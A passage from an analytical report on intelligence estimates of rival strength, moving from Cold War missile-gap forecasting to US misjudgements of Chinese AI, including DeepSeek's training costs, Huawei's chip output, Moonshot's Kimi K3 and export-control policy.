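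Agencies could also attach numbers to their judgements, because people can use the same phrase to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

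Numbers also make it possible to keep score. A common measure, the Brier score, is

$$\text{score} = (\text{stated probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose one agency had given a 70% chance that the Soviets would have more than 100 launchers in mid-1961, and another had given 20%. The first would have scored 0.49 and the second 0.04. One result proves little, but a long record would have shown which agencies usually guessed too high. The Air Force was right about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb, then far too high about missiles. A president who knew its record could have discounted its warnings without ignoring them.

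Probabilities would have helped the Admiralty less in 1909. It considered 13, 17 and 21 German ships, and assigning odds to those three numbers would still have left out the true figure, ten. But if officials had been required to estimate the chance of fewer than 13, someone might have asked how often German yards delivered late.

Net assessment compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses together. It helps to show how much the number of a rival's weapons matters, though it doesn't make the count more accurate. Grey made a rough net assessment when he reminded Parliament that Britain's older battleships would still matter a good deal while the new type was scarce. In 1960, when some Americans worried about Soviet missiles, the United States had well over 1,000 bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. The CIA's estimates usually left such comparisons out, because the agency regarded American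 forces as the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon created an Office of Net Assessment in 1973.

A net assessment, which compares the two sides' forces, can also be more alarming than a count of the rival's weapons. Many American bombers stood on a few dozen bases, and a missile attack would have given them little warning. If the Soviets needed three missiles for each of 50 bases, 150 missiles might have crippled the force, but 10 could not have. The CIA projected 150 for mid-1961. A net assessment based on that projection would have made the missile gap look even more dangerous.

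### Who gained from overrating the rival?

In most of these cases, whoever made the most alarming forecast stood to gain from it. The Air Force operated American bombers and land-based missiles and projected the most Soviet ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, projected the fewest. Mulliner and Dawson worked for companies that sold weapons to the Admiralty. Opposition politicians in 1909 and 1960 could accuse the government of neglecting defence, while the government kept much of its evidence secret.

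Self-interest doesn't explain every overestimate. McKenna argued against his own political interests, and the refugee physicists wanted to stop Hitler, not to enlarge a budget. Rivals also contributed to the overestimates. Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles to convince the Americans, and Tirpitz placed contracts early after denying that he did such things, so the Admiralty didn't believe him when he later told the truth about completion dates.

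Officials also had more reason to fear underestimating a rival than overestimating it. An official who forecasts 17 ships and sees only ten can argue that the country's firm response discouraged the rest, but that excuse isn't available when the forecast is too low.

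## Where have judgements of AI rivals already gone wrong?

Some American judgements of Chinese AI in 2025 and 2026 were too low and others were too high. In one case, officials' judgement went from far too low to too high within six months. The best-documented errors concern the cost of a DeepSeek model, the number of chips Huawei could make, and the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### DeepSeek and the $6 million figure

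On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Commentators soon repeated that R1 cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors seem to have reasoned that developers would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so few.

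The figure came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which the company had published a month earlier. It described V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, so

$$\text{cost} = 2.788 \text{ million} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek stated in the same report, which was already public in January 2025, that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments with architectures, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries, the cost of buying chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

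The figure itself is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, which is a word or part of a word. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only part of itself at a time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

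To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips had to sustain about a third of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is a normal rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did a similar calculation and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours.

People compared the figure with the wrong costs. In February 2025, for example, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. A fairer comparison is between final runs. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, or about $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. Nearly all of the difference comes from the design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many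 as V3.

The choice between a fiftieth and an eleventh makes a big difference to an estimate of response time. The section on chips described a 100-day run that needed about 145,000 H100s. To match it, a rival would need about 2,900 H100s at a fiftieth of the compute, or about 13,000 at an eleventh. Even 13,000 would be too few if the leader had already adopted the same design, because the leader's 145,000 would already reflect the saving.

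### What R1 taught about export controls

R1 exposed one real American error, which was overestimating the country's technological lead. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that when the United States first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, some experts thought American technology was three years or more ahead. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

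People drew opposite lessons from it. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* argues that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley thought the controls were too loose. In February they jointly called for restrictions on the H20, as OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) reports. The administration decided in April to leave H20 sales alone, restricted them soon afterwards, and allowed them again in July.

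R1 couldn't settle this argument. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls and which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of the gaps in the first rules than of whether the later ones worked. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that controls can't completely prevent near-frontier models, which seems right. But it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Efficient methods don't remove that problem, because American developers can adopt them too and apply them to many more chips.

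Later evidence mostly supports him. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek served R1 slowly to save computing power. In December 2025, DeepSeek again named compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. V4 did not appear until April 2026, when CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips but did most of the training on Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки*, which cites the Financial Times.

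The investors who expected demand for chips to collapse were also wrong. Within a year Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion. People clearly misread the $6 million figure, though the effect of the export controls is still disputed. The controls didn't stop DeepSeek from coming close to the frontier in January 2025, but they probably made it harder to stay there.

### How many chips could Huawei make?

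On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. When a congressman asked whether this was the government's formal projection, Kessler confirmed that it was the government's assessment, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. He also warned Americans against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

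Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the official figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Their estimate depended on two stockpiles. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of American controls. China had also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung supplied seven million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of a ban on such sales.

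The 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, uses two dies and eight stacks of memory, so the number Huawei can finish is

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{memory stacks}}{8}\right)$$

The 13 million memory stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. Once they ran out, Huawei would depend on the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expected to supply about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, however many dies Huawei had, so they expected Huawei's chip output to fall.

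By December 2025 some American officials expected Huawei's output of AI chips to rise steeply. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. McGuire, writing that month for the Council on Foreign Relations, used a middle case and a deliberately generous one.

| Estimate by | Date | Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
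|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese memory |
| Officials cited by Bloomberg | December 2025 | | A few million (910C only) |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, generous case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |

The best later figures come from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. About half of the 2026 total would be the newer Ascend 950. If these figures are right, Huawei shipped about 750,000 chips in 2025, nearly four times the government's maximum, and will make at most about 750,000 910Cs in 2026, far fewer than "a few million".

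Patel and colleagues' estimates were close for 2025 but too low for 2026. They were about right on Chinese memory, which Epoch AI now expects to be enough for about 240,000 chips. But they had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use such memory. Like the Americans who counted Soviet uranium, they measured a real bottleneck fairly well but underestimated the rival's ability to work around it.

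McGuire's middle case was too low in both years. His main conclusion, that Huawei would produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, was still right because Nvidia's lead was so large.

Some of this is still uncertain because Huawei doesn't publish its shipments and the 2026 total is partly a plan. Kessler may have meant only chips with dies from Chinese factories. His figure would then be less wrong but much less useful, since Huawei could also sell chips with TSMC's dies. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues published a figure of 805,000. The lower estimate looks more like their forecast for 2026.

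Revenue provides a rough check on how many chips Huawei sold. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. That is $37,500 a chip if Huawei sold 200,000 and $10,000 if it sold 750,000. An analyst with reliable prices could tell which is more likely, but the price of one chip is hard to work out because customers often buy whole systems.

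### Did the estimate lead to the H200 decision?

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. According to Bloomberg's source, he approved the sales after concluding that they carried less risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system with 384 of the company's 910C chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips.

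They may have been right about one system. A Chinese company could buy something as good as Nvidia's NVL72, but Huawei could not make nearly enough of them for China as a whole. If Huawei's CloudMatrix performs as well as the NVL72, it still needs more than five Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip, and Huawei was short of chips. McGuire calculated that even on his generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of a larger successor by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems.

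The claim that this belief drove the decision comes from one unnamed person. McGuire, who opposed the sales, wrote that concern about Huawei drove the decision "in part", and there were other motives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed for looser controls and met Trump privately days before the decision. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that some officials saw the H200 as a compromise, since Huang had wanted to sell a Blackwell chip. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said publicly that one aim was to take market share from Huawei. Officials also wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology, while American customers kept an 18-month advantage in chips.

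These other arguments also depended partly on Huawei being strong. If Huawei could meet only a small part of Chinese demand, the United States had little market share to win back, and each H200 would mostly add to China's computing power. The high estimate probably didn't cause the decision by itself, but the decision would have been much harder to defend without it.

The administration was more plainly wrong about how China would respond. Trump said President Xi Jinping had reacted positively, but four days after the announcement Sacks said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. The formal rule, which followed in January 2026, limited sales to China to half the number of chips Nvidia sold to American customers and added a 25% tariff. By May, ServerNews reports, deliveries still hadn't begun. Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips, and American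 rules required the H200s to stay in China. UDN reports that senior Chinese officials had taken offence when the American commerce secretary said China could buy Nvidia's fourth-best product, and that regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

The overestimate of Huawei had done little visible damage by then, mainly because China refused what the United States offered. People still disagree about whether the sales would have been wise. Someone who thinks dependence on Nvidia gives Washington lasting influence could support them even with an accurate count of Huawei's chips. Huawei is also still improving. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by nine months, while admitting that it couldn't meet demand. McGuire had expected the 960, which he thought would be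 the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, at the end of 2027.

### Kimi K3 and the vanished lead

Before Kimi K3, prominent people gave very different accounts of the American lead. In January 2026 President Trump said several times that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", weeks after his officials had reportedly judged Huawei's systems comparable to Nvidia's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell chips in China, had said China was "nanoseconds" behind. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* rated Trump's claim half true, because most experts put the lead in models at a few months but thought the lead in chips was larger. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment came closer to estimating a response time, saying he expected a Chinese company to match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months.

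After Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called the American lead in advanced AI "gone". On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at designing web pages and similar coding tasks. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in general text. Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", to the surprise of many in Washington. His newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared the fall in American technology shares to the one that followed R1.

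At that stage, outsiders could use K3 through Moonshot's service but could not download it. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, noted that nobody could fully check many of Moonshot's claims until it released the weights, which it planned to do on 27 July. Axios mentioned that American companies were about to release stronger models, but its headline went well beyond a ranking of which answers people preferred.

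A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one test, each model tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41, while the most capable models averaged 20. K3's score is unlikely to be bad luck, because even a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 only 5% of the time.

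The institutes also used the simulated company network described in the section on tests of released models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, the best American models reached step 28.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven out of ten. So K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, but much less reliably than the best American models.

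The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber ability. The institutes could run just a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based K3's overall cyber score on the browser benchmark alone. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Switching safeguards off is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it understates how much K3 might help an ordinary attacker compared with the American models, whose public versions have safeguards on.

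McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the results put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber ability. The blogger scaling01 estimated that K3 was between one and a half and about five months behind in general ability, depending on the index. The claim that the whole American lead had gone was therefore wrong, clearly so for hacking. How far behind K3 was at coding and everyday work is still debatable, and the gap may have been very small for a company choosing a product.

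Moonshot matched another model's test scores but couldn't offer its own model on the same scale. Within days it had to stop accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, offered an explanation of how Moonshot had come so close. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The Straits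 Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised possible sanctions the day before, and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in Chinese ones.

Moonshot didn't respond to the accusations at first, then denied them, according to *CNN*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a CNN report. Moonshot credited K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture (see the section on copying). *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang also disagreed with Kratsios.

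Kratsios published no evidence for his claim, and several researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said that evidence was lacking. Others doubted the claim because Anthropic had released Fable only in June, a few weeks before K3. The timing is a good reason to doubt that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, since Moonshot must have started pretraining much earlier. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, where distillation helps most.

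Outsiders had some evidence of their own, because K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. By themselves, such answers are weak evidence that Moonshot deliberately copied Claude, but Anthropic's September count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude makes this more likely. Only Anthropic can check that count.

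The claim about chips was also stated with more certainty as people repeated it. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot "likely" used the chips in Thailand for training. Nine days later, McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on them. ChinaTalk later cited signs that several leading Chinese models used Blackwell chips, so the claim is plausible, but no public evidence ties K3 to particular servers. Which chips Moonshot used affects estimates of China's capacity to respond, because Washington can cut off rented chips.

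### The policy debate after K3

K3 revived the argument over export controls, much as R1 had. CNN said K3 raised new doubts about the restrictions and about whether the best AI requires huge spending on data centres. McGuire thought it showed instead that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips moved policy in the direction he favoured.

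Washington also debated whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and the administration was reportedly considering a ban. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they said would push innovation abroad. Anthropic didn't sign, though Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Semafor's technology editor argued that a government can't stop software at the border and should strengthen its defences instead.

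Axios raised the concern that if China really had caught up, tougher safety rules could slow American developers just as their rival was speeding up. The first reports implied that the Americans had no lead to give up for safety, while the six-month estimate implied they had a small one. But a six-month lag in hacking ability was weak evidence of how long Moonshot would take to match the next American model.

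### Has China misjudged the United States?

Clear cases of Chinese misjudgement are hard to find, probably because Chinese agencies publish few assessments of American AI and Chinese officials rarely have to defend their estimates in public. The lack of documented errors is therefore not evidence that Chinese estimates are more accurate.

The nearest thing to a documented case concerns China's estimate of its own chip supply. When China turned away the H20 in 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was either bargaining for better chips or didn't appreciate how few it could make itself. He considered bargaining far more likely, and Patel and colleagues also considered it possible. But Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing still discouraged companies from buying it. This makes the bargaining explanation less convincing, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips.

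UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones, and that the only problem was producing enough of them, which he expected to become easier after about five years. That estimate of the gap looks optimistic for individual chips, since Huawei's newest is slower than Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Liang also had a reason to reassure his investors.

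Beijing may also have understood the shortage and accepted a few years of slower progress in exchange for independence from American suppliers. In that case, its refusal of the H200 was not a misjudgement. To tell whether it was, outsiders would need to know what Chinese officials expected Huawei to produce, and those estimates aren't public.
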